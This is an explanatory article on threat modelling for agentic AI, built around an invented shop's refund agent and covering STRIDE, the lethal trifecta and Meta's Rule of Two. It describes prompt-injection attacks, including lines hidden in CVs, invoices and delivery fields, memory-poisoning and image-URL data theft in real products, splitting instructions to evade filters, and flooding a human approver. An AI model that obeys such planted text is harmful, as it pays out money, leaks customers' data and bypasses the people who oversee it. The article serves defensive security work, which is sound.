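# Threat modelling for probabilistic and agentic AI applications

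## Threat modelling, and what changes when software is probabilistic and can act

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what can go wrong with a system and what to do about it, preferably before release. The result is a threat model, a written description of the system, its potential problems and the team's planned responses. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define the practice slightly more narrowly, as analysing representations of a system for security and privacy concerns. Software teams developed threat modelling for ordinary programs, and some of its assumptions hold less well for programs built around a language model.

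### The four questions

Most modern threat modelling relies on four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Shostack (2024) dates their wording to 2006 to 2014 and defends it almost word by word.

1. What are we working on? The team describes the system, often as a data-flow diagram (a drawing of the components, data stores and outside parties, and of the data that moves between them), though a whiteboard sketch will do. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps attention on the part that is changing now, which is still cheap to alter.
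2. What can go wrong? The plain wording avoids a debate about what counts as a threat, and people with no security training can answer it.
3. What are we going to do about it? "How will we fix it?" would be too narrow, since a team can also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or remove its cause. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity cards: if nobody uses the pictures again, the team may decide not to collect them.
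4. Did we do a good job? At first this meant mechanical checks, such as whether a diagram existed and whether someone had filed the bugs. It now also covers whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time. The Manifesto asks for a "good enough" job instead, which Shostack thinks helps beginners but draws attention away from the long view.

Threat modelling is worth doing early because a sketch is easy to change, while changing an interface that other programs already use means changing all of those programs too.

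### STRIDE

The second question is hard to answer without a list to start from. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's product teams a checklist of six threat types, known by their initials as STRIDE, to go through during design. The paper appeared in an internal journal and was not publicly available for more than a decade. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* calls it revolutionary because earlier experts had published the threats they found, but this paper was the first to structure the process of finding them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a 2004 Microsoft book made the method popular. The examples below are all from the 1999 paper.

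| Threat type | What happens | An example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | A web page copies the system's log-on screen exactly, and users type their passwords into it |
| Tampering | Someone or something changes data improperly | A program lets a user modify a file without checking that the user may do so |
| Repudiation | A person can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise | A user deletes sensitive files on a system that keeps no record of who touched them |
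| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not see it | The file system gives a new file the disk space of an old one without wiping it, and the new owner reads the remains |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | One process takes up all the processor's time |
| Elevation of privilege | A user gains rights beyond those due | Over-long input overruns a memory buffer, and the attacker's code runs with the operating system's own rights |

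Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) acknowledges that the six types overlap, since an attacker who has gained privileges can go on to tamper with data. The overlap matters little when STRIDE is used to search for threats, because a team that finds the same threat under two letters loses only a few minutes. Sorting threats by type is useful because each type has a known set of countermeasures.

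Kohnfelder and Garg also defined three terms. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit that vulnerability. Their lists include programming errors such as miscalculations, so STRIDE allowed for threats without an attacker from the beginning, though most of its examples involve one.

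### How a language model produces output

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It reads its context, meaning all the text and other input in front of it, and computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random with those weights, appends it to the context and repeats the step. The temperature, $T$, controls how even the probabilities are. Suppose the text so far is "Your refund is" and only three continuations are possible, "approved", "pending" and "refused", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ they are about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100% and the output should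 be the same every time, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically".

In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this randomness, which comes from the implementation, from the randomness that designers add deliberately. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then follows from a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several types of processor and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

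### Agents, tools and the refund agent

A model that only writes text becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it choose and carry out actions to pursue a goal. It acts through tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The model outputs a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer context. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

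From here on, the running example is an invented shop with an agent that reads 20,000 customer emails a day. The agent looks up orders, keeps notes on customers between sessions and replies by email. It issues refunds of up to €200 on its own and asks a clerk about larger ones.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks for an ordinary agent on an online shop's support desk. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. In another, two customer accounts look alike. In a third, a customer claims in a ticket comment that a staff member already agreed to a full refund.

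### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, separates two forms. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model through the conversation, as when a customer tells the refund agent that its policy has changed and every claim now qualifies. In indirect injection, the instructions are in other content that the model processes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. An attached invoice or a delivery note from a courier's system could carry similar instructions to the refund agent.

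Email blurs the distinction somewhat, because one message can contain the customer's own words, a quoted thread and three attachments. In threat modelling, it is usually more useful to ask who could have written each piece of text and what actions it could trigger.

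## Three changes to the classical assumptions

In guidance published in February 2026, Microsoft attributes the shift in threat modelling for AI systems to their nondeterminism, their instruction-following bias, and their expansion through tools and memory.

### Nondeterminism

Classical threat modelling assumes that an analyst can trace what a program does with a given input and that the program will do the same on the next run. Ordinary software sometimes violates this assumption, for example through timing bugs, but rarely enough that a passed test counts as solid evidence.

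It holds poorly for agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. One of their two test sets simulates a customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common breach of the rules. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones but were still inconsistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks with five runs each. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, so a single run of each task could have produced a pass on any of the other 12.

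The old assumption would still fail if the randomness were removed. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and this changed the result for many models. Customers will also phrase the same request in different ways, and Microsoft points out that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects. The analyst therefore has to reason about a range of behaviour, and one clean test of the refund agent is only a single sample of it. That range includes rare and severe outcomes, which will soon occur at 20,000 emails a day.

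### Instruction-following bias

The assumption weakened here is that untrusted input is only data. This assumption has also failed in classical software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, the program inserts it into its own command, and the database executes the combined command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can never become a command.

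David C argues that language models have no equivalent of this fix, because a model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token in a sequence of text. Developers also train models to be helpful and compliant, which makes them easier to manipulate. Zhang tested this on five models with 100 scripts in which customers seek concessions that the policy forbids. The most consistently effective technique was to split an instruction into harmless-looking parts and have the agent put them together. The test covered only the agent's first reply, with all tools switched off, so it measured promises rather than actual payouts.

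David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this weakness properly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model itself, and therefore treats the model as an untrusted component. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures. That claim applies only to models without an enforced separation of control and data, and it leaves open how rare successful injections could become or how little they could achieve.

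Filtering out every instruction in untrusted text would also remove requests the refund agent is meant to act on, such as "Please send the replacement to my new address."

### Expansion through tools and memory

Classical practice assumes that a program has a fixed purpose, that someone can set its permissions in advance, and that its parts lie in separate zones of trust. A phone app is the standard case, because its developer knows what it does and requests the matching permissions at installation. An agent's task isn't fixed, so the access it needs depends on the conversation and can change partway through. In a companion article on its development process, Microsoft lists the resulting entry points for unsafe input, including retrieved data, plugins, external services and the agent's own memory.

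The harm an attacker can do through prompt injection depends on the tools the agent can use. David C's rule is to assume the attacker has direct access to those tools and will do the worst they allow. For the refund agent, that means refunding up to €200 on any order, reading any customer's order history, and sending email in the shop's name.

Memory lets a single successful prompt injection affect later conversations, even if the user never reopens its source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which an injection in a document or website wrote malicious instructions into the memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image.

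Tools also let an agent's errors accumulate quickly. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent, with no attacker involved, got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, divides the subject differently from Microsoft. It lists six sources of weakness: the blurred line between instructions and data, persistent state, authority through tools, untrustworthy feedback from the environment, errors that grow over long tasks, and effects that arise among several agents. Microsoft's third heading has to cover nearly all of these, which makes it much broader than the other two. The survey's six do not include run-to-run variation, so neither list is a complete checklist.

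## Attack, misuse, accident and emergent harm

The same wrong refund can come about in four ways, and they call for different analysis.

- An attack is a deliberate exploitation of a weakness, as when a planted line in an invoice makes the agent refund an order that the sender never placed.
- Misuse is harmful use of functions that work as designed, whether on purpose, as when a customer reports one parcel after another as lost, or by mistake, as when a clerk treats the agent's summary of a claim as proof.
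- An accident is harm that nobody intended and that follows from an error or breakdown, as when the agent confuses two customers with similar names.
- Emergent harm arises from interactions or from behaviour that nobody specified, so that an inspection of each part alone does not show it.

The agent's notes could produce the last kind. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of constructed tests for agents with memory, includes a scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then also gives them to customers who had signed for their goods. The earlier refunds and the notes about them may all have been correct.

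## Describing the system: assets, data flows and trust boundaries of an agent

Teams usually answer the first of the four questions, "What are we working on?", with a diagram. For an agent, it helps to first write two short lists, of what is worth protecting and what the agent must never do, and then check the diagram against both.

### Assets and a never-do list

A conventional asset list includes databases, passwords and money. Microsoft adds user safety, user trust, and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions, all of which apply to the refund agent. A customer who reports that a heater gives off sparks may keep using it if the reply only says that a return label is on its way. Customers also assume that an email from the shop's address speaks for the shop, so a false promise does damage even if no money moves. Integrity of instructions means that only the shop sets the refund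 policy, and integrity of actions means that each refund matches an order and an amount that the policy supports. Microsoft claims that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures, but the first claim is plausible, since nothing alerts a shop when customers stop believing its emails.

The never-do list answers another of Microsoft's questions: "What actions should this system never take?" For the refund agent, it might contain these:

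- pay money to any account other than the one that paid for the order
- refund more than the customer paid, counting earlier refunds
- pay out more than €200 on one order without a clerk's decision
- reveal one customer's details to someone else
- tell a customer to keep using a product that the customer has reported as dangerous

Each line describes an event that someone could find in a log, unlike "handle personal data with care". The first three concern only accounts, amounts and orders, so ordinary code can check them before a payment. The last depends on what a sentence means, and no simple check will catch every case. Microsoft advises rethinking any feature that a team can't defend without unacceptable harm.

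### The refund agent's diagram in words

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends that teams map the real architecture, including prompt construction, memory, tools, outside data and the points where a person approves something. The deployed version matters because threats can depend on the deployment architecture, as *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found for a payment protocol for agents. The refund agent has eight parts.

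1. The email inbox accepts messages from anyone.
2. Prompt assembly is ordinary code that runs before each call to the model. It joins the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the notes on the customer, the email and any earlier tool results into one context.
3. The model reads that context and outputs a request for a tool or a final answer.
4. The order database holds orders, addresses and delivery records, which a lookup tool returns on request.
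5. The customer notes are short texts that the agent writes through a tool. Prompt assembly adds them to the context the next time that customer writes.
6. The refund tool sends payment instructions to the shop's payment provider.
7. Outgoing email sends the model's text in the shop's name.
8. The clerk receives requests for larger refunds and returns a decision.

Two arrows on this diagram lead back to prompt assembly. One carries tool results within a conversation, and the other carries notes days or weeks later.

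### Why prompt assembly is a trust boundary

The trust boundary in this system belongs at prompt assembly, where separate pieces of text from developers, the shop's records and strangers are combined into one. A conventional diagram would draw the boundary around the shop's own servers, with the inbox at the edge and prompt assembly well inside. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a software developer who helped coin the term prompt injection, describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Microsoft calls the prompt assembly pipeline "a first-class security boundary" and warns that assumptions about trust build up there as code retrieves, transforms and reuses text.

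Prompt assembly is also the last point at which ordinary code can still track where each piece of text came from. The code can add a label such as "customer's text follows", but the label is only more text, and a sender can imitate it. If an email ends with the line "Staff note: full refund agreed", and prompt assembly also introduces genuine staff notes with "Staff note", the two look alike in the context. Summarising also obscures the source of the text. When the agent condenses a long email into a two-line note, the program files the note as the agent's own, and a later session treats it as the shop's record.

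*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, calls this line the context boundary. It also names an execution boundary, which separates generated text from real actions. The refund agent crosses the execution boundary whenever a program turns the model's output into a payment or an email.

### Tracing each source to each tool

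The analyst records who can write to each source that reaches the context. This list is often longer than the source's name suggests.

| Source | Who can write to it | An example of a path to a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's instructions | The shop's developers | A mistaken edit to the policy changes every refund after it |
| Tool descriptions | The developers, or the supplier of the tool | A misleading description leads the model to call the wrong tool |
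| Email text | Anyone, and the sender can also alter the quoted thread | An invented staff promise in the thread leads to a refund |
| Attachments | The sender, or whoever produced the document | A hidden line in a delivery note leads to an email with another customer's address |
| Order database | Staff, the courier's system, and customers through fields such as delivery instructions | Text in a delivery field leads to a refund on a different order |
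| Customer notes | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it has read | A false note about an agreed exception leads to a refund next month |
| The clerk's decision | The clerk, and anyone at all if it arrives as an ordinary email | A forged approval leads to a refund above €200 |

Customers fill in some fields of the order database, so it is not a fully trusted source even though it is internal. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which researchers exploited a similar gap in Salesforce's Agentforce. They typed instructions into a public form for sales enquiries, and the form stored the text in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of other potential customers and leaked them to the researchers' server through the web address of an image.

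Outsiders can influence at least four of the refund agent's sources: emails, attachments, order fields and notes. Three of its tools have lasting effects because they issue refunds, send email and write notes. These sources and tools form twelve pairs to examine. It is safest to start by assuming that every pair is connected, because all the text ends up in one context and the model can call any tool. For each pair, the analyst writes down what would stop the attack if the model followed an instruction planted in the source, and records a finding if nothing would. For a delivery field and the refund tool, for example, the entry might read "€200 limit per refund; nothing checks that the order belongs to the sender".

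A single attack may also cross several boundaries in sequence, according to *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on open agentic systems. The paper lists boundaries between content and agent, between planning and execution, and between memory and future sessions. A planted line crosses all three if the agent saves it as a note and a later session issues a refund because of that note.

### What the classical diagram leaves out

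An arrow in a conventional diagram stands for code that makes a particular call under known conditions. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) observe in *ACaM* that decades of security tools rest on the assumption that code fixes how a program's components interact. In a diagram of an agent, the arrows only mark calls that the model could make. The model picks the tools, their order and their inputs at run time, and may pick differently on the next run. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that an agent's data flow and control flow (which instructions run, and in what order) are "unavoidably intertwined", and treats the two as one.

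The analyst can draw the actions available to the agent, the credential each one uses and the point where someone must approve it. Drawing every path is impractical because there are too many. The refund agent has five tools: order lookup, note writing, refunds, outgoing email and requests to the clerk. They allow $5^6 = 15{,}625$ different sequences of six calls, without counting the possible order numbers and amounts.

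**Reachable actions** include what an agent can do by combining tools. Santra and colleagues give the example of an agent with two tools that look harmless. One fetches news and keeps its access key in a memory area that both tools share. The other saves the user's preferences by sending that whole area to a preferences server, including the key, which the server doesn't need. Their program finds such paths by building a graph of the agent's components and the channels between them, then tracing secrets on their way out and, separately, untrusted text on its way in. It needs separate traces because a single scale from public to secret would class a stranger's text as public, and the text's origin would be lost once it mixed with confidential data.

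Santra and colleagues ran the program on 43 agents from public code repositories, with an average of about six tools each. It found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials, and they confirmed by hand that each one existed in the code. They built working exploits for only ten of the program's more serious findings, so most of the paths are possible attacks that still need checking. The method also needs the tools' source code, which a shop may not have for a supplier's service. Where the code is available, it is a better guide than the tool's description, because earlier studies cited in the paper found that the two differed in 10% to 13% of cases.

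The refund agent's list is short enough to check by hand. Looking up an order and sending an email are each harmless, but together they can disclose one customer's address to another. Repeated calls are also a risk if the €200 limit applies to each call, because three calls can then pay out €600 on one order without involving the clerk.

A **credential** is the key or password with which a tool logs in to another system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Suppose the refund tool uses the shop's main key at the payment provider. That key can refund any amount on any order, and the €200 limit exists only in the shop's own code. The diagram should show the key's full rights, because a bug in that code would expose them. Narrowing those rights is part of choosing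 controls.

**Approval points.** Microsoft asks where the system requires human approval and how it enforces this. A prompt that tells the agent to ask a clerk before refunding more than €200 does not enforce approval, because a planted instruction can contradict it. A limit in the refund tool's code applies whatever the model outputs. The diagram also needs an arrow for the clerk's answer, showing whether it goes back to the model or releases the payment directly through a button. If it returns as text in the context, the model still decides whether to pay. The diagram should also show whether the clerk sees the original email or only the agent's summary of it.

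### The lethal trifecta

With the diagram finished, the team can apply two quick tests. Willison published the first, the lethal trifecta, in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data

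The refund agent has all three. Its order database and notes hold private data, it receives mail from strangers, and it sends replies outside the shop.

External communication is easy to overlook. Willison reports a May 2026 case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images from outside servers, which allowed the same kind of leak as in the Salesforce case even though the messages appeared to stay internal. An arrow from the refund agent to a customer's mailbox therefore also represents a data flow to any server from which the email loads an image.

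Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three capabilities, and that the outbound channel is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests, though planted text can still distort the answers. The refund agent can't give up its outbound channel so easily, because it has to answer customers. Replying only to the sender's address would not be enough, since the attacker may be the sender.

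Anthropic's results from August 2026 raise the question of whether the test is still necessary. An outside firm made 720 injection attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, against Anthropic's recent models in a coding agent whose auto mode screens actions automatically. None succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the work. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. The attempts also targeted a coding agent, so they provide little evidence about a refund desk.

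The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledged in *Prompt injection* (November 2025). If the shop removed the refund agent's email tool and blocked every other way for data to leave, the agent would pass the trifecta test. A line hidden in an attached invoice could still make it refund €200 for goods that had arrived in perfect condition.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, also covers harmful actions. Its name comes partly from a guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison, in *Chromium Docs* (2025), quotes: code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's rule is meant to hold until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

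- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a record or a balance) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

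The refund agent has all three properties in every session, so it breaks the rule whenever it pays €150 or answers a customer without approval. Meta describes three ways to comply for a similar email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which a shop can't do. It could work without access to private data and sensitive systems, but then the refund agent could not look up an order. Or a person could approve what it sends. At 30 seconds per email, approving 20,000 a day would take about 167 hours, the full-time work of about 21 clerks.

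Approval at that pace may offer little protection. Willison reports an Anthropic study, published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers each worked through a session where one permission request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for automatic screening, and clerks who check refunds may do better than these developers. But Meta also warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

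The phrase "within a session" can mislead when an agent has memory, because content from earlier sessions can carry over. Suppose a nightly job reads the customer notes and pays any outstanding refunds. It has A as well as B and C, even though it opens no email, because customers' emails influenced those notes.

What the rule covers also depends on how broadly the analyst reads B. Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter for security, for instance in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the shop's payment system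 falls under B even if it reveals no data.

Meta says the rule does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. If the shop let the refund agent take requests only from clerks and removed all text that customers could influence, the agent would have B and C without A and would satisfy the rule. It could still confuse two customers called Anna Berg and refund the wrong one.

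## Listing threats: STRIDE and the frameworks made for agents

Once the team has a diagram, it can ask "What can go wrong?" Pairing each source of text with each tool shows how planted text can cause an action, but it doesn't reveal a missing record, a flooded inbox or a customer who denies having asked for something. STRIDE prompts the team to look for those too.

### STRIDE-per-element

Teams usually apply STRIDE at trust boundaries. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes the routine as breaking the system into components, finding the boundaries and listing the threats at each one. In STRIDE-per-element, a more thorough variant that Microsoft developed in the 2000s, the team goes through every element in the system diagram and considers only the STRIDE categories that apply to that type of element.

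| Kind of element | Letters to consider | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | Customers, the courier, the payment provider, the clerk |
| Process (running code) | All six | Prompt assembly, the model, the refund tool, outgoing email |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, and also repudiation if the store is a log | The inbox, the order database, the customer notes |
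| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Every arrow between the parts |

The chart leaves out combinations that make no sense or that the team can't act on. A data flow has no privileges, for example, so elevation of privilege doesn't apply to it. The shop can't secure a customer's computer, so the team considers only whether someone could impersonate the customer and whether the customer could later deny having done something.

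For the refund agent, this gives 8 combinations for the outside parties, 24 for the processes and 9 for the stores. That makes 41, plus three for each arrow. Many of these combinations need only a sentence.

The model is the hardest element to examine in this way. To find tampering threats in ordinary code, an analyst looks for ways to change the program or its data. For the model, the team should also treat the context as something an outsider can tamper with.

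### The six letters for the refund agent

| Letter | Element | Threat | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Customer | A stranger writes from an address almost identical to a customer's | The agent discusses the customer's order with the stranger |
| Spoofing | Outgoing email | A fraudster imitates the agent's emails and adds a link for "claiming your refund" | Customers type their card details into a false page |
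| Tampering | Customer notes | An email leads the agent to save the note "need not return goods" | Later refunds go out although nothing comes back |
| Tampering | Flow from the courier to the order database | Someone changes a parcel's status from "delivered" to "lost" | The shop refunds goods that the customer has |
| Repudiation | Customer | A customer asks for a new delivery address and denies it once the parcel has gone | The shop sends the goods again at its own cost |
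| Repudiation | Refund tool | The payment record shows the order and the amount but not the text that the model had read | Nobody can tell whether a mistake or a planted line caused the refund |
| Information disclosure | Model | A sender gets the agent to describe which claims it approves without a clerk | Fraudsters write claims to match |
| Information disclosure | Outgoing email | A reply about one order includes another customer's address | A stranger learns where the customer lives |
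| Denial of service | Email inbox | Someone sends thousands of messages with very long attachments | Real complaints wait, and the bill for the model rises |
| Elevation of privilege | Model | A line hidden in an invoice leads to a refund on an order that the sender never placed | The sender directs the shop's money without an account or a password |

In the chart, repudiation applies to logs, but none of the eight parts in the refund agent's diagram is a log. The team has to add one that keeps the full context behind each payment. Because the log will hold copies of customers' emails, it needs its own entries for tampering, disclosure and denial of service.

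The chart misses some threats to the clerk. It treats the clerk as an outside party, subject only to spoofing and repudiation, so the team considers forged approvals and decisions the clerk later denies making. But an attacker can also submit hundreds of claims for €201, just above the agent's limit, until the clerk approves them without reading them. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) calls this an oversight saturation attack and classes it as denial of service. It also describes attacks that use an agent's confident but false statements to persuade people, and classes those as spoofing. Since the shop relies on the clerk's judgement as a safeguard, the team should check the clerk against all six STRIDE categories, as it would a process.

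### Two methods called STRIDE-AI, and ASTRIDE

Several researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI, and two unrelated methods have ended up with the name STRIDE-AI.

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published their STRIDE-based method in 2021 and developed it further in 2022. It covers the assets that people create and use while building a machine-learning model, such as raw data, labels, training sets and the trained model. The analyst works out how each asset could fail, then assigns each failure to a STRIDE category according to the security property it threatens, such as authenticity for spoofing or integrity for tampering. The method suits a team that trains its own model, but the shop buys access to a finished one, so most of these assets belong to its supplier. The method would become relevant if the shop trained a small model on past claims to sort new ones.

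*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, May 2026) reinterprets each letter of STRIDE as a particular threat to AI systems. The middle column below gives the paper's interpretation and example, and the last column gives a refund-agent threat that interpretation doesn't cover.

| Letter | Reading in the 2026 STRIDE-AI | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation: a service claims to offer free access to GPT-4 and records the code that users submit | A stranger poses as a customer |
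| Tampering | Data or model poisoning: someone plants hidden triggers in the training data | Someone changes a delivery record |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss: with logging off, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause | A customer denies having requested a new address |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion: repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patient data from its training | A reply contains an address from the order database |
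| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion: specially made inputs maximise energy use and delay | Claims for €201 fill the clerk's queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass: a prompt gets a model to produce content that its safety training should prevent | A planted line leads to a refund of €150 |

The new readings add useful cases, but a team that used only those would lose the breadth that makes STRIDE useful. The mapping for elevation of privilege is the most debatable. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz argue that getting around this safety training is a way of gaining privilege. That makes sense for a chatbot, where developers mainly withhold certain kinds of text, but an agent's power lies in its tools and credentials. Paying €150 is an ordinary action for the refund agent, so safety training would not normally prevent it.

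Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz apply the label "alignment bypass" more loosely in their sandbox test, where it includes instructions planted in a customer's email. A team that used only the example from their table would try to make the refund agent write forbidden content and would learn nothing about its payments.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six letters of STRIDE and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and interference with the model's reasoning. ASTRIDE is also a program that automates the analysis. Three models trained to read diagrams each list threats, and another language model merges the lists. For training and testing, Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 diagrams that software had generated along with their threat labels. Good results on these diagrams would show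 that the models can reproduce the labels, which is easier than finding threats in a real system.

The extra letter ensures that somebody asks about prompt injection, which a newcomer might never think of under "tampering". But each of the other letters stands for a kind of harm, while A stands for the part of the system where the harm starts, so most A threats also belong under another letter. A false customer note, for example, also counts as tampering. The category also combines problems that need different countermeasures. For example, a limit on refunds doesn't protect the notes.

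The shared name has caused some confusion. In their survey of earlier work, Bandara and colleagues list Mauri and Damiani's extension of STRIDE but attribute "STRIDE-AI" to a separate team, Zhou and colleagues. A threat model based on STRIDE-AI should therefore cite the authors and year.

### The confused deputy

The invoice with the hidden line is listed above under elevation of privilege, but it could also go under other STRIDE categories. The line passes for an instruction from the shop, which is spoofing. It alters the context and then the accounts, which is tampering. If the agent's reply confirms details of the order, information disclosure fits too. The same overlap appears in Narajala and Narayan, who class the redirection of an agent's reasoning as tampering and the resulting unauthorised action as elevation of privilege. The invoice causes both.

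Elevation of privilege is also a slightly odd fit, because nobody gains a right. The agent was already entitled to refund €150, its credential was valid, and every access check passed. Security specialists call such an agent a **confused deputy**, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

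OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, applies the term to an agent that has more privileges than its user and can't tell an authorised request from an injected instruction. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the same problem between two agents. A programming assistant with a powerful access token for the code-hosting site GitHub leaks the token to a less trusted agent when handing over a task. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and it uses the token to delete a private code collection or make it public.

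OWASP recommends giving the agent only the privileges it needs to act for a particular user, and checking that this user is allowed to request the action. In the shop, ordinary code could compare the sender's address with the address on the order before any refund. That check would stop the hidden line in the invoice, but not a customer who talks the agent into an undeserved refund on their own order. It also would not stop a line planted in the courier's delivery record, because the agent reads that record while handling an email from an honest customer, who passes the check.

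Teams use the STRIDE letters to look up countermeasures, so filing this threat under the wrong letter can lead them to one that doesn't stop it. Authenticating the sender, the usual defence against spoofing, doesn't prevent a genuine supplier from sending a malicious invoice. Integrity checks against tampering would only confirm that the invoice arrived as the supplier wrote it. Access control, the standard defence against elevation of privilege, would allow the payment because the agent has the right to make it. To defend against a confused deputy, the team needs to know whose request led to the action and whether that person was entitled to the result.

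### A wrong refund with no attacker

Kohnfelder and Garg's six STRIDE categories don't prompt an analyst to look for plain errors of judgement. Suppose the agent confuses the two customers called Anna Berg and refunds the wrong order. Nobody has posed as anyone else, altered data or gained rights. The records are complete, the service is running, and if the reply contains no private details, nothing has leaked. The error fits none of the six categories, although their definition of a threat would cover it.

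The STRIDE table is also missing the rejection of a valid claim and the reply that tells a customer to keep using a sparking heater. The reply is on the shop's never-do list, so the team can catch that second gap by comparing the finished table with the list.

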